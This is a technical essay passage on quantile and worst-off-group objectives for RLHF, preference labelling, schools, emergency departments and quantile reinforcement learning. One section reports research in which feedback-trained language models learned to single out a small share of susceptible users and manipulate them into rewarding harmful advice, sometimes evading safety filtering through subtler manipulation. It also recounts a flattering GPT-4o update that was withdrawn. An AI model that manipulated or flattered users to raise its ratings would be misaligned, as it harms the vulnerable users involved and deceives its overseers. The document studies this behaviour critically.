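Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. In the coffee study, both methods that served everyone the same mix raised average utility above the untrained level but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group would have been better off without any training on the feedback. Training thus sacrificed a minority, as measured by human ratings, though on a small scale and with little at stake. In the second study, training helped even the worst-served group, partly because two of the six answers were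 factually wrong and few people wanted them.

The protection covers only groups that the developer names in advance and can recognise in use. It applies to each group's average, so a minority within a group can still lose. The error in the guarantee depends on how many of a group's members the developer samples, so small groups require a large overall sample. For a group that makes up 1% of users, the developer would have to sample about a hundred times as many people overall to reach the same precision as for the whole population.

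### Choosing whom to ask

Labels from people are expensive, so developers often use another model to predict what people would choose. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a limited number of human labels when a model supplies the rest in *Who Should We Listen to More?*.

WAPA measures a person's utility as the accuracy, from 0 to 100%, of the labels that represent their preferences. It estimates where a small language model's guesses are wrong by comparing them with those of three other models, then buys the label that would add most to a welfare function. For that function, the designer can use the plain mean or a concave curve from the power-mean family, and can give a chosen group extra weight.

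The table shows results for one collection of invented personas from Africa, with human labels for 20% of the comparisons. The figure for the worst-off tenth is the lower-tail mean at α = 0.1, and the target group is a random tenth of the personas.

| How labels are chosen | Mean | Worst-off tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
| At random | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
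| Where the small model is least certain | 86.75 | 81.83 | 85.70 |
| WAPA, plain mean | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
| WAPA, concave curve and double weight on target group | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

Knowing where the errors were mattered far more than how the welfare function weighted them. Choosing labels by the small model's uncertainty raised the mean by more than a point compared with choosing at random, but barely changed the result for the worst-off tenth. WAPA with a plain mean objective raised both. Replacing the mean with the concave curve, while still weighting everyone equally, raised the worst-off tenth by a further 0.08 to 0.29 points on all four main collections.

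With the plain mean, doubling a named group's weight raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points. But more than a third of the budget went to a tenth of the personas, and both mean utility and the utility of the worst-off tenth fell. Adding the concave curve recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-off tenth. Giving priority to a group the developer names can therefore leave badly served people outside that group worse off.

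Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels and tested how well the models predicted the personas' preferences. In two of the collections, changing the welfare function shifted each result for the personas seen in training by at most 0.13 points. Using WAPA instead of random choice or the small model's uncertainty improved results by at least 0.37 points. Differences that are clear in the training data can thus nearly disappear in the trained model. However, the preferences were synthetic, and accurate prediction does not ensure welfare, since a model can predict what one person wants and still serve someone else.

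### A low quantile of the learned score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score for each response with a distribution of possible scores. The distribution is narrow when labellers agree and wide when hidden context divides them, so a developer can see when the average conceals a disagreement.

Researchers tested this on data in which some labellers had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In a pooled reward model, helpfulness can offset harm, so a sufficiently helpful answer to a dangerous request can score well. The researchers instead ranked responses by a low quantile of each one's score distribution, which is low whenever a response scores poorly on either standard. This made the reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

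This method uses a quantile objective in RLHF, but the quantile is taken over hidden context, not people's welfare. In this experiment, the hidden context was the instruction that labellers followed. Even if it were the labeller's identity, the quantile would describe opinions of one response, not how well each person fares under the whole policy. A model could avoid every response that some group strongly dislikes and still consistently give that group mediocre answers. The method resembles a veto on divisive responses, which is useful when the danger is a single harmful answer.

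### Users who reward harmful answers

Users' own feedback can also fail because some people approve of answers that are bad for them. In the cases discussed so far, the people whom training harms have at least voted against the responses that harm them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive ratings from simulated users. Some of these users responded well to manipulation, for example by giving high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged a harmful habit, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and target them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

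A model that adapts to each user does not have to trade one group against another, because it can raise the 98%'s ratings with good answers and the 2%'s ratings with harmful ones. A mean objective rewards both. A median objective gives the model no reason to start targeting the 2% or to stop. Maximin, which protects the worst off, doesn't help if it identifies them by their own ratings, because the users being harmed look satisfied. If those users started out with the lowest ratings, maximin would make manipulating them the top priority.

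The researchers also added standard safety training and used another language model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but they don't measure how often real users are susceptible to manipulation or how strongly they would reward it.

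In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

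The average measures had looked good. Automated evaluations were positive, and users who tried the new version in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It acknowledged that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and said it would block future releases over qualitative warnings even when A/B results looked good.

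OpenAI's account supports one part of the argument from the simulated users: ratings can rise while the quality of advice falls. It does not show that the harm fell on a minority, because the flattery affected users in general and OpenAI published no breakdown of who was worse off. It is reasonable to guess that a vulnerable person loses more from having a bad plan praised than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet loses from flattery, but OpenAI's account includes no measurement of this.

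### Finding such harm in a deployed model

A company could look for the same pattern with the A/B tests it already runs. Suppose an update raises a measure of user well-being by 0.05 for 98% of users and lowers it by 1 for the other 2%, and the measure's standard deviation across users is about 1. The mean rises by 0.029. With 100,000 users on each version, that is more than six times the standard error, so the result looks like a clear success.

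If the company can identify the 2% before the test, it has about 2,000 of them on each version, and their loss of 1 is more than thirty times the standard error. A company with millions of users therefore has enough data, and the difficulty is deciding in advance which groups to examine. Candidates include people who mention a mental illness, write in a minority dialect, or use the model for many hours a day. Recording such traits also raises privacy problems.

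Without the groups, the company can still compare the lower tails of the two distributions to check whether the new version leaves more users very badly off. But the comparison cannot identify which users lost, for the same reason that Cui and Han cannot observe individual treatment effects. It can also miss harm to users who were doing well before and are now average.

Researchers have to measure how well a model serves each group with something other than the ratings used in training. Independent experts could judge a sample of conversations from each group, or researchers could ask users weeks later whether the advice had turned out well. The survey would have to include people who had stopped using the service, because otherwise a model that drives a minority away would appear to have improved.

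## What happened when quantile, threshold and majority targets were used

A quantile objective doesn't measure how far people fall below its chosen rank, but an optimiser won't necessarily exploit this. It may have no way to help some people at others' expense, or the people who carry out its plans may refuse to do so. Schools and hospitals have long worked under targets that resemble quantile objectives, and researchers have measured who gained.

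Suppose a school must get at least 70 of its 100 pupils to a pass mark. It succeeds exactly when the 31st-lowest score reaches the mark, however low the thirty scores below it are. An emergency department that must deal with 95 of every 100 patients within four hours succeeds exactly when the sixth-longest wait is no more than four hours, however long the five longest waits are. Each target depends only on the result at one rank. As with counts of people below a poverty line, the easiest way to meet the target is to help those just short of the threshold.

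Maximising a quantile always gives an organisation a reason to improve the outcome at the chosen rank, whereas a target gives it none once the target is met. A department where 95% of patients wait three hours and fifty minutes does as well on the target as one where they wait an hour. If the penalty for missing the target is all or nothing, a department that cannot reach 95% also has no reason to move from 80% to 90%.

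### Pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who passed state tests. Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines how test scores changed after each reform for pupils at different levels of attainment. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably in the middle of the distribution but not among the least academically advantaged pupils. The pass mark was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards whichever pupils were near it.

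ASCD, an American association of educators, summarises an earlier version of the study and gives an estimate that the law may have failed to help, or even harmed, more than 25,000 black and Hispanic pupils in Chicago's public schools. If the weakest pupils learned as much as they would have without the reform, they missed a gain that others received, but if teachers took time away from them, others gained at their expense. Flat scores fit the first possibility better, though they don't rule out that some pupils lost while others gained.

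In *Below the bubble* (2005), Jennifer Booher-Jennings studied how teachers made these choices at one urban elementary school in Texas. The school practised what she describes as "educational triage", diverting resources to "bubble kids", who were close to passing the state test. It also favoured pupils whose results counted towards the school's rating over those whose results did not. Teachers referred some pupils for special education to try to keep their low scores out of the rating. A school can therefore raise its pass rate by changing which pupils the rate covers, even if no pupil learns more.

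Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* quotes a scene from a later article by Booher-Jennings, in which a consultant tells teachers to sort pupils by colour. Green is for pupils certain to pass, yellow for those who could pass with a little help, and red for those who have no chance of passing or whose scores do not count. The consultant advises concentrating on the yellow group because it offers "the biggest return on your investment". An algorithm whose reward was the pass rate would do something close to this. Booher-Jennings attributes the teachers' cooperation to pressures that had led them to equate good teaching with high scores.

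But a much larger study did not find the same pattern. *Study Finds No ‘Educational Triage’ Driven by NCLB* (Viadero, 2007) reports that Matthew Springer analysed three years of scores for 300,000 elementary and middle school pupils in an unnamed western state, looking for disproportionate gains among pupils in the middle of the range. His results were evidence against the claim that schools were neglecting pupils at either end.

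The position of the pass mark may explain part of the disagreement. If 85% of pupils pass, those just below the mark are among the weakest, so a teacher who concentrates on them helps the bottom of the distribution. If only 40% pass, those just below the mark are average pupils, and the weakest are far below it. Neal and Schanzenbach's finding that attention shifted with the mark fits this explanation, but it does not show that the mark was low in Springer's state. Test scores also cannot show whether a teacher ignored a particular child. The Texas study used direct observation, which can show this, but it covered only one school.

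### Four hours in an English emergency department

England's hospitals provide the best evidence for such a target. From 2004, they had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later cut the share to 95%. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospital did badly, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

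Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, study the target with a method called bunching. When a rule rewards staff for finishing before a deadline, unusually many visits end just before it and unusually few just after. Researchers use the rest of the distribution to estimate how long visits would have lasted without the rule, then compare that estimate with the actual lengths. On this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' visits by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, which ends the emergency visit and so can help meet the target.

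Gruber and colleagues estimate that mortality fell by 14% despite these distortions. If 30 in every 1,000 affected patients would otherwise have died, that is about four fewer deaths per 1,000.

The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved these lives. To separate the two explanations, Gruber and colleagues compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding. They report in a column for the economics site VoxEU that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but did not fall more in groups with larger increases in admissions. They describe this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the shorter waits reduced mortality.

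The 14% describes patients whose visits the target changed. It doesn't cover those who still waited longer than four hours, and the target doesn't measure how much longer they waited. Once a patient has been there for four hours and one minute, the hospital has missed the deadline for that visit, and another three hours makes no difference to its result against the target.

Such delays can be dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* describes a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018. The study estimated one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. In a hospital with 100,000 emergency visits a year, the 95% target allows 5,000 patients to wait longer than four hours. If all of them needed a bed and got one after six to eight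 hours, about 61 more would die at that rate, and the hospital would still meet the target. The real number would be lower, because many patients who wait more than four hours go home and others are admitted before six hours.

None of this evidence establishes that hospitals neglected patients who had passed the limit. Doctors can see when a patient is getting worse, and they have reasons to act besides meeting a target. But once a patient had passed the limit, the target gave staff no extra reason to act, whereas a penalty for every additional hour would have.

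The hospital target also tends to leave out fewer people than a pass rate does, and for less time. It allows long waits on at most one visit in twenty, while a school may have a much larger share of pupils far below the pass mark. Most patients go home within a day, and someone who waits too long on one visit may be seen promptly on the next. A pupil who is far below the mark in September will probably still be there in March, so the school has the same reason to focus on other pupils all year.

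### Policies chosen by an algorithm

A computer searching for the best policy provides a cleaner test of what an objective rewards than teachers or doctors do, because it optimizes only that objective, while they have motives beyond their targets. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, the computer treats everyone whose characteristic X is at or below a cutoff. The table gives approximate results calculated from the simulation's formula.

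| What the cutoff maximises | Share treated | Mean outcome | 0.1-quantile | Mean of worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% | 21.40 | 18.95 | 17.54 |
| Standard Gini welfare | 41% | 21.31 | 19.31 | 18.42 |
| 0.1-quantile | 30% | 21.17 | 19.35 | 18.67 |
| Mean of worst-off tenth | 17% | 20.94 | 19.31 | 18.77 |
| Nothing (nobody treated) | 0% | 20.50 | 19.17 | 18.67 |

Compared with treating nobody, maximising the mean raises the average outcome by 0.9 but lowers the average among the worst-off tenth by 1.1. Maximising the 0.1-quantile leaves the worst-off tenth about where they would be without treatment.

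The quantile policy nevertheless allows larger shortfalls, which its objective ignores. For example, it treats a person with X at 0.25, while the policy for the worst-off tenth does not. Treatment lowers this person's chance of ending up below 19.35 from 18% to 14%, but if they do end up below it, their average shortfall is 1.3 instead of 0.5. The quantile policy treats them anyway because the quantile rises when fewer people fall below that line, however far they fall.

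### Estimating the average of the worst-off

With real data, each person's outcome under the other treatment has to be estimated. Fan and colleagues' estimator for the lower-tail mean works as follows:

1. Choose a policy and a level of outcome, η. A person's shortfall is the amount by which their outcome under the policy would be below η, or zero if it would be above.
2. Divide the average shortfall by α and subtract the result from η. For a given policy, the highest number that any η produces is the average of the worst-off share α.
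3. Predict each person's shortfall with and without treatment from the records of similar people. Correct these predictions using people whose actual treatment matches the policy, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it.
4. Search for the policy and the η that together give the highest score.

Policy A from the earlier example, with ninety people at 12 and ten at 0, illustrates the second step. At η = 12 the average shortfall is 1.2. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 6, and subtracting this from 12 leaves 6, the average of the worst-off fifth. Any other η gives 6 or less.

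The third step combines two methods, so the estimate is still reliable if either the predictions or the assumed chances of treatment are right. The predictions for each person come from a model trained on other people, to stop the model from fitting the chance variation in that person's own data.

Fan and colleagues applied this to the 9,223 applicants in the job-training experiment. The programme had offered places to a random two-thirds of them, and the outcome was their earnings over the next 30 months. Policies could use only education and earlier earnings to decide who got an offer. The table compares average earnings under five policies.

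| Policy | Worst-off quarter | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Train nobody | $377 | $15,241 |
| Train everybody | $451 | $16,520 |
| Best for the mean | $453 | $16,673 |
| Best for the worst-off 30% | $525 | $16,093 |
| Best for the worst-off quarter | $531 | $15,773 |

The worst-off quarter earn 14.6% less under the policy that maximizes mean earnings than under the policy that is best for them. Choosing the second policy lowers the population's mean earnings by 5.4%.

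In dollars, the same comparison looks less favourable to the worst-off. Their average rises by $78, while everyone else's falls by about $1,226. Since the others are three times as numerous, they lose about $47 for every dollar the bottom quarter gains. A planner would prefer that policy only if they valued a dollar at the bottom more than 47 times as much as a dollar elsewhere. Aiming at the worst-off 30% instead is much better value, because it costs the bottom quarter only $6 and raises the overall average by $320.

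The $78 is also uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the $531 runs from $439 to $622, and one that allows for ties between policies runs from $146 to $915. The policy with the highest estimate also tends to be one whose estimate is too high by chance. In tests on synthetic data modelled on the same programme, the estimated maximum for the worst-off quarter was too high by $82 on average with samples of 5,000, and by $44 with samples of 10,000.

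In an earlier version of the paper, Fan and colleagues also compare policies on the full synthetic population of a million, where every outcome is known. The worst-off quarter average $1,119 under the policy that is best for them and $1,029 under the one that maximises the mean. The overall averages are $14,346 and $14,644 respectively, so others give up about $14 for each dollar the worst-off quarter gain. This supports the claim that maximising the mean can leave the poorest worse off, but it is not independent evidence, because the synthetic population was generated by a neural network trained to imitate the original records.

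### Training an AI to win a majority vote

Like the median, the result of a majority vote doesn't depend on how much a minority loses. Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used reinforcement learning to design a rule that people would vote for. Groups of four played an investment game online. Each player received coins, with one player often receiving more than each of the other three, and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among the players. After playing under two rules, people voted for the one they preferred.

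The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained a rule to win votes from these simulated players. They tested the rule on new human players against rules that people had designed. The learned rule reduced the initial inequality, penalised players who contributed little, and won the majority vote.

In a simple example of what a rule has to balance, one player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each. They all contribute everything, and the fund grows by 60%, from 16 coins to 25.6.

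| How the fund is divided | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to coins contributed | 16 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Among the three poorer players only | 0 | 8.5 |

If only one round mattered and people voted for their own gain, the last rule would win by three votes to one. But a rich player who expects nothing back will keep the 10 coins next time. The fund then comes to 9.6 coins, and each poorer player gets 3.2, which is no more than under the first rule. So when people play several rounds before voting, a rule that takes everything from the rich player can lose votes among the majority too.

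The second rule still leaves the rich player with 6.4 coins instead of the 10 they could have kept. Measured against the players' starting coins, this sacrifices a minority, though the player who loses started with the most and ends level with the others. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would approve.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority, in which a system built to please most people overrides the interests of the rest. Their game tests only a mild form of it, because the rich player in the minority had coins that the others wanted, which gave the majority a reason to keep that player contributing. A poor minority whose cooperation the majority does not need lacks this protection.

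In a 2025 follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and others trained a system to maximise the players' total return. Players received resources from a common pool and chose how much to give back. The learned policy produced a large surplus that was more equal than under the alternatives, and it temporarily gave less to players who did not reciprocate. The mean objective favoured equality here because the pool shrank if people stopped contributing. In a call list like SAHELI's, by contrast, calling a mother who has been left out does not make more calls available to the others.

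### Carrying the evidence over to AI systems

Suppose a scheduler learns to run an emergency department and receives a reward of 1 for each patient who leaves within four hours. A doctor becomes free when one patient has waited three hours and forty minutes and another has waited four hours and five minutes. Only treating the first patient can still earn a reward, so the scheduler sends the doctor there. If other patients keep nearing the limit, the second patient can wait indefinitely. A human manager under the same target has the same incentive but would also have to answer to the patient, the nurses and perhaps a court.

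On that reasoning, a trained system would exploit such a target more than schools and hospitals did. But a system can exploit only the differences it can detect and act on. Fan and colleagues' policies used two facts about each applicant, which left little room to single out the people whose losses would not count. The teachers in Texas knew each pupil well enough to colour-code them. A chatbot that responds to every message separately is closer to the teachers. For example, some models learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation.

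Nobody yet knows how often this would happen in a deployed system. The pass marks and the four-hour limit applied to people, the quantile policy comes from a simulation with one adjustable cutoff, and the voting experiment involved small sums of money. A more direct test would train two schedulers on the same simulated hospital, one rewarded for the share of patients seen within four hours and the other penalized for every hour that anyone waits. Comparing the longest waits under each would measure how much harm the target allows when nothing else constrains the scheduler.

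## Optimising a quantile over a sequence of decisions

A four-hour limit is easy to turn into a reward, because the share of patients seen in time is an average. Maximising a quantile of the return is harder, because standard algorithms build a long plan out of the best short plans, which works for a mean but generally not for a quantile.

### Why a mean allows planning one step at a time

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation. Without discounting, it is

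V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the highest expected reward the agent can still collect from state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. An algorithm can start at the last decision and work backwards, keeping one number for each state.

The mean can be maximised one decision at a time for two reasons. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so rewards already collected do not affect which action is best now. The overall mean is also a weighted average of the means for each possible future, so improving the plan for one future always raises it.

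Quantiles have neither property. In *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023) point out that a quantile of the total reward is not the sum of the quantiles at each step. Suppose each of two independent steps gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each step has a median of 0, but the total is at least 1 with probability 0.64, so its median is 1.

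Improving the plan for one possible future can also lower the overall median. Suppose a run ends at 0 with probability 0.4. Otherwise the agent chooses between 1 for certain and a gamble that gives 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4.

| Option | Median at the start | Median at the choice | Mean at the start | Mean at the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
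| Gamble | 0 | 3 | 1.08 | 1.8 |

At the start, the gamble leaves 64% of runs at 0, so its median is 0. Once the agent reaches the choice, the gamble returns 3 in most cases and has the higher median. The same option has the higher mean at both points, because the chance of ending early multiplies both options' means by 0.6.

A few other objectives allow planning backwards without keeping track of past rewards. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) mentions exponential utility, which averages e^(λG) over runs, where G is the return. A reward of r multiplies every later value by e^(λr), so their order stays the same. A negative λ gives bad runs more weight, so this objective can express caution. Among smooth increasing functions of the return, only linear and exponential ones allow the agent to ignore past rewards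 when planning. If it maximises the average square root of the return, the best action can depend on how much it has already collected.

### Commit or re-plan

An agent that maximises a median can re-plan at every step, considering only the rewards still to come. In the example, it then takes the gamble, so its median from the start is 0 although 1 was available. If it foresees this, it will give up almost 1 in reward at the start to have the gamble removed. If it gives up 0.5, it ends with −0.5 or 0.5, which is 0.5 less in every run than if it had simply taken the certain option. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, warn that re-planning can lead to dominated results of this kind.

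They prefer to choose the best plan at the start and keep to it. Armstrong's single "ultra-choice" applies the same idea to a whole life. The drawback of keeping to a plan is that the best action now depends on things that did not happen. If the chance of an early ending were below one in six, the gamble would have a median of 3 from the start as well. So two agents with identical prospects should act differently if one had faced a chance below one in six and the other a chance above it, even though both have already escaped the early ending.

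Gilbert and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan that does reasonably well when judged both from the start and from later steps. They leave it for future work.

A deployed system may have no clear start. A call list like SAHELI's runs for years while mothers join and leave, so the best plan depends on which week the designers treat as the start. If a company retrains its system every month to do what is best from then on, it is re-planning, whether or not it means to.

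### Searching over a threshold

To find the best committed plan, Gilbert and colleagues turn the problem into a series of ordinary ones:

1. Pick a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest possible returns.
2. Find the policy with the highest chance of beating it. This is a mean objective, with a reward of 1 at the end of a run that beats the threshold and 0 otherwise.
3. If the chance is above 1 − τ, raise the threshold. If not, lower it. Then repeat.

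Each round halves the range, so ten rounds locate the best quantile to within 0.001 when returns run from 0 to 1. In the example, the certain option exceeds a threshold of 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the search for the best median moves up. No option exceeds 2 with a probability above 0.36, so the search moves back down. It converges on 1 and selects the certain option.

The second step requires the agent to know its total so far as well as its current state. If it needs 10 points and has 9, it should avoid risk, but if it has 3, it may have to take risks. Once a run can no longer beat the threshold, every action scores 0 and the agent has no reason to limit further losses. The quantile leaves out these losses for the same reason that it leaves out losses among people far below the chosen rank.

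Gilbert and colleagues timed the main planning step on random problems with up to 2,250 states and on the problem of choosing how many of a data centre's 20 to 40 servers to keep on. They also compared policies on a random problem whose rewards they had altered to skew the returns. The policy with the best mean had only a low chance of a high reward, while the policy for the 0.1-quantile achieved the highest reward level attainable in at least 90% of runs.

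This search requires the probabilities in advance. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to an agent that learns from experience. Their method builds on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. The agent learns to maximise its chance of reaching the current threshold. Meanwhile, the method lowers the threshold slightly if the estimated chance is below 1 − τ and raises it slightly if not. The threshold has to change much more slowly than the value estimates, so that the agent's goal stays almost fixed while it learns.

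They tested this on a model of the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where a contestant faces up to 15 questions and can leave with the money won so far. With τ = 0.3, the threshold approached the fourth-lowest of the possible final results, and the estimated chance of doing at least that well approached 0.7. The longer of the two runs took 10 million learning steps.

### Carrying a quantile level forward

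Another method keeps track of the quantile level τ instead of the reward so far. This level limits the share of runs that may fall short, which for a median must be less than half. In the example, the 40% of runs that end early fall short, so less than another 10% of all runs may do so. That is fewer than one in six (0.1/0.6) of the 60% that continue. At the choice, the agent should therefore maximise the 1/6-quantile instead of the median. That quantile is 1 for the certain option and 0 for the gamble, so the agent keeps to the original plan without having to remember it.

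Li, Zhong and Brandeau turned this idea into a general planning method in 2022, as Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues describe. Their algorithm treats the quantile level as part of the state and works backwards over pairs of states and levels. Like the threshold search, it works only if the probabilities are known.

Several algorithms do the same for the lower-tail mean (CVaR). *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this approach is correct for quantiles but can give a suboptimal policy for CVaR, however finely the algorithm divides the levels. Earlier work had assumed that it makes no difference whether the agent chooses its policy before or after the worst cases are picked out, a "saddle point" property that does not always hold.

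Suppose half of all runs pay 1.5, and in the other half the agent chooses between 1 for certain and a coin toss for 4 or nothing. The objective is the average of the worst half of all runs. With the certain option, that average is 1. With the toss, the worst half consists of the quarter of all runs that get 0 and another quarter that get 1.5, so the average is only 0.75 and the certain option is better.

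The step-by-step method has to fix how much of the worst half comes from each branch before it settles the choice. The least favourable division takes the worst two-thirds of the branch with the choice and the worst third of the other. Over the worst two-thirds of their outcomes, the certain option and the toss both average 1, so the method ranks them equally. It also predicts an overall average of 1.17, which no policy achieves.

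A different method can still optimise the lower-tail mean exactly. Fan and colleagues' formula, η minus the average shortfall divided by α, turns it into an ordinary average for any fixed η, so an algorithm can search over η and solve a standard problem for each value, again with the reward so far as part of the state.

### Following the gradient of a quantile

These methods keep a table of states, which is impossible for a language model or a large scheduling system. In these systems, the policy is a neural network whose parameters, θ, determine the probability of each action. Training changes θ in small steps, each in the direction that raises the objective.

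Let F(r; θ) be the probability that the return is at most r, f(r; θ) its density at r, and q(θ) the τ-quantile. F(q(θ); θ) equals τ for every θ, and differentiating this gives

∇q(θ) = −∇F(r; θ) / f(r; θ), evaluated at r = q(θ)

So the quantile rises when a change in the policy leaves fewer runs at or below it. The formula is hard to use directly because it contains both the unknown quantile and the unknown density. Jiang and colleagues get round this in an algorithm called QPO. The density is positive, so leaving it out changes the length of the step but not its direction. After each run with return R, the algorithm makes two updates:

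q ← q + β(τ − 1[R ≤ q])

θ ← θ − γ · 1[R ≤ q] · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The expression 1[R ≤ q] is 1 if the run ended at or below q and 0 otherwise, π is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken, and β and γ are step sizes. At τ = 0.1, the estimate q rises by 0.1β after a run above it and falls by 0.9β after any other run, so it settles where a tenth of runs end at or below it. The policy update makes the actions of a run less likely if the run ended at or below q, and does nothing after a run above q. Over time γ becomes much smaller than β, so that q keeps up with the changing policy.

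An earlier version, *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Hu and Peng, 2022), also divides the step by an estimate of the density to speed up training. In both papers, a variant called QPPO reuses the data from each batch or run for several updates. The 2023 paper reports that the algorithms beat existing ones on the quantile criterion in simulated investment and inventory problems. QPO reaches the best policy if the objective has a single peak, but otherwise it may stop at a lower peak.

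The updates give the same weight to a run that ends just below q and one that ends in disaster, so the objective ignores how far a return falls below q. Training on the mean would weight each run by its return.

QPO also assumes that the quantile changes smoothly with θ. In the example with the early ending, if the agent takes the gamble with probability x, the median is 1 when x is below 5/12 and 0 otherwise. A small change in the policy therefore usually has no effect on the median, but near 5/12 it can drop the median from 1 to 0.

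### Buffered quantiles

In August 2026, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues proposed smoothing out such jumps by averaging the quantiles just below the target. Their lower-buffered quantile is

B(τ, β) = (1/β) ∫ Q(u) du, from u = τ − β to u = τ

where β is now the width of the buffer. With τ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, it averages the quantiles from 0.3 to 0.5. In the example, the buffered median is 0.5 − 1.2x for x up to 5/12, so it falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 as the agent gambles more often, and training can follow the slope.

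The buffered quantile approaches the ordinary quantile as β shrinks to zero, and equals the lower-tail mean at β = τ. For values in between, it still leaves out the worst outcomes. A buffered median taken across people would leave out policy A's ten losers unless β were above 0.4.

The learning algorithm, UCB-BQRL, keeps the set of transition probabilities consistent with its data. Before each episode (one run of up to H steps), it finds the combination of probabilities and policy that gives the highest buffered quantile. It then runs that policy and updates the set. The buffer in episode t is τ/log(e + t), so training starts with the lower-tail mean as its objective and moves slowly towards the quantile. For the median, the buffer is still about 0.07 wide after 2,000 episodes.

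Regret here is the total shortfall from the best achievable quantile. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the paper proves that with high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most about

H²√(SAT)/τ + H·e^(τ/ρ)

The first term grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. The second term can be enormous when ρ is small. Here ρ is the smallest gap, over all policies, between τ and the share of a policy's runs that end strictly below its τ-quantile. In the example, ρ is 0.1, from the certain option, and e^(τ/ρ) is about 148. If the chance of an early ending were 0.49 instead of 0.4, ρ would be 0.01 and e^(τ/ρ) about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee would be useless in practice.

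A better algorithm might shrink that term but could not remove the difficulty. The paper also proves that, for any learning algorithm, there are problems with only two states in which regret is at least proportional to (H/ρ)√(AT) once T is large enough. When ρ is small, a slight change in the probabilities can move the quantile from one end of the scale to the other.

Calculating a quantile exactly can be very hard, even with known probabilities and a fixed policy. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that the problem is PP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether most possible inputs to a logical formula make it true. The same holds for buffered quantiles. If each of 30 steps gives either nothing or a reward of a different size, there can be over a billion possible totals, whereas calculating the mean takes 30 multiplications and a sum. When rewards are small whole numbers,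 many totals coincide and calculating the quantile is manageable.

### Selling an asset

The exact planner has to store every achievable distribution of returns, so the researchers tested a simplified one. The simplified planner uses re-planning, which means it keeps one continuation for each situation and picks the action with the highest buffered quantile from that point on. In the example with the early ending, it would take the gamble once the buffer was narrower than 0.3. In the test problem, a seller starts with an offer of 5, on a scale from 0 to 24, and can wait for up to nine more random offers, but must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next.

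With the median as the target and prices rescaled from 0 to 1, UCB-BQRL's total shortfall after 2,000 episodes was 1.15, averaged over three training runs. UCBVI, which maximises the mean, had a shortfall of 9.13, and the next-best method had 114.43. UCBVI does not use τ, but like UCB-BQRL it learns the probabilities and plans with them. So most of UCB-BQRL's advantage over the remaining methods probably comes from planning with a learned model, not from the quantile objective.

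The problem is simple enough to work out the medians directly. The table gives them for three rules on the original scale.

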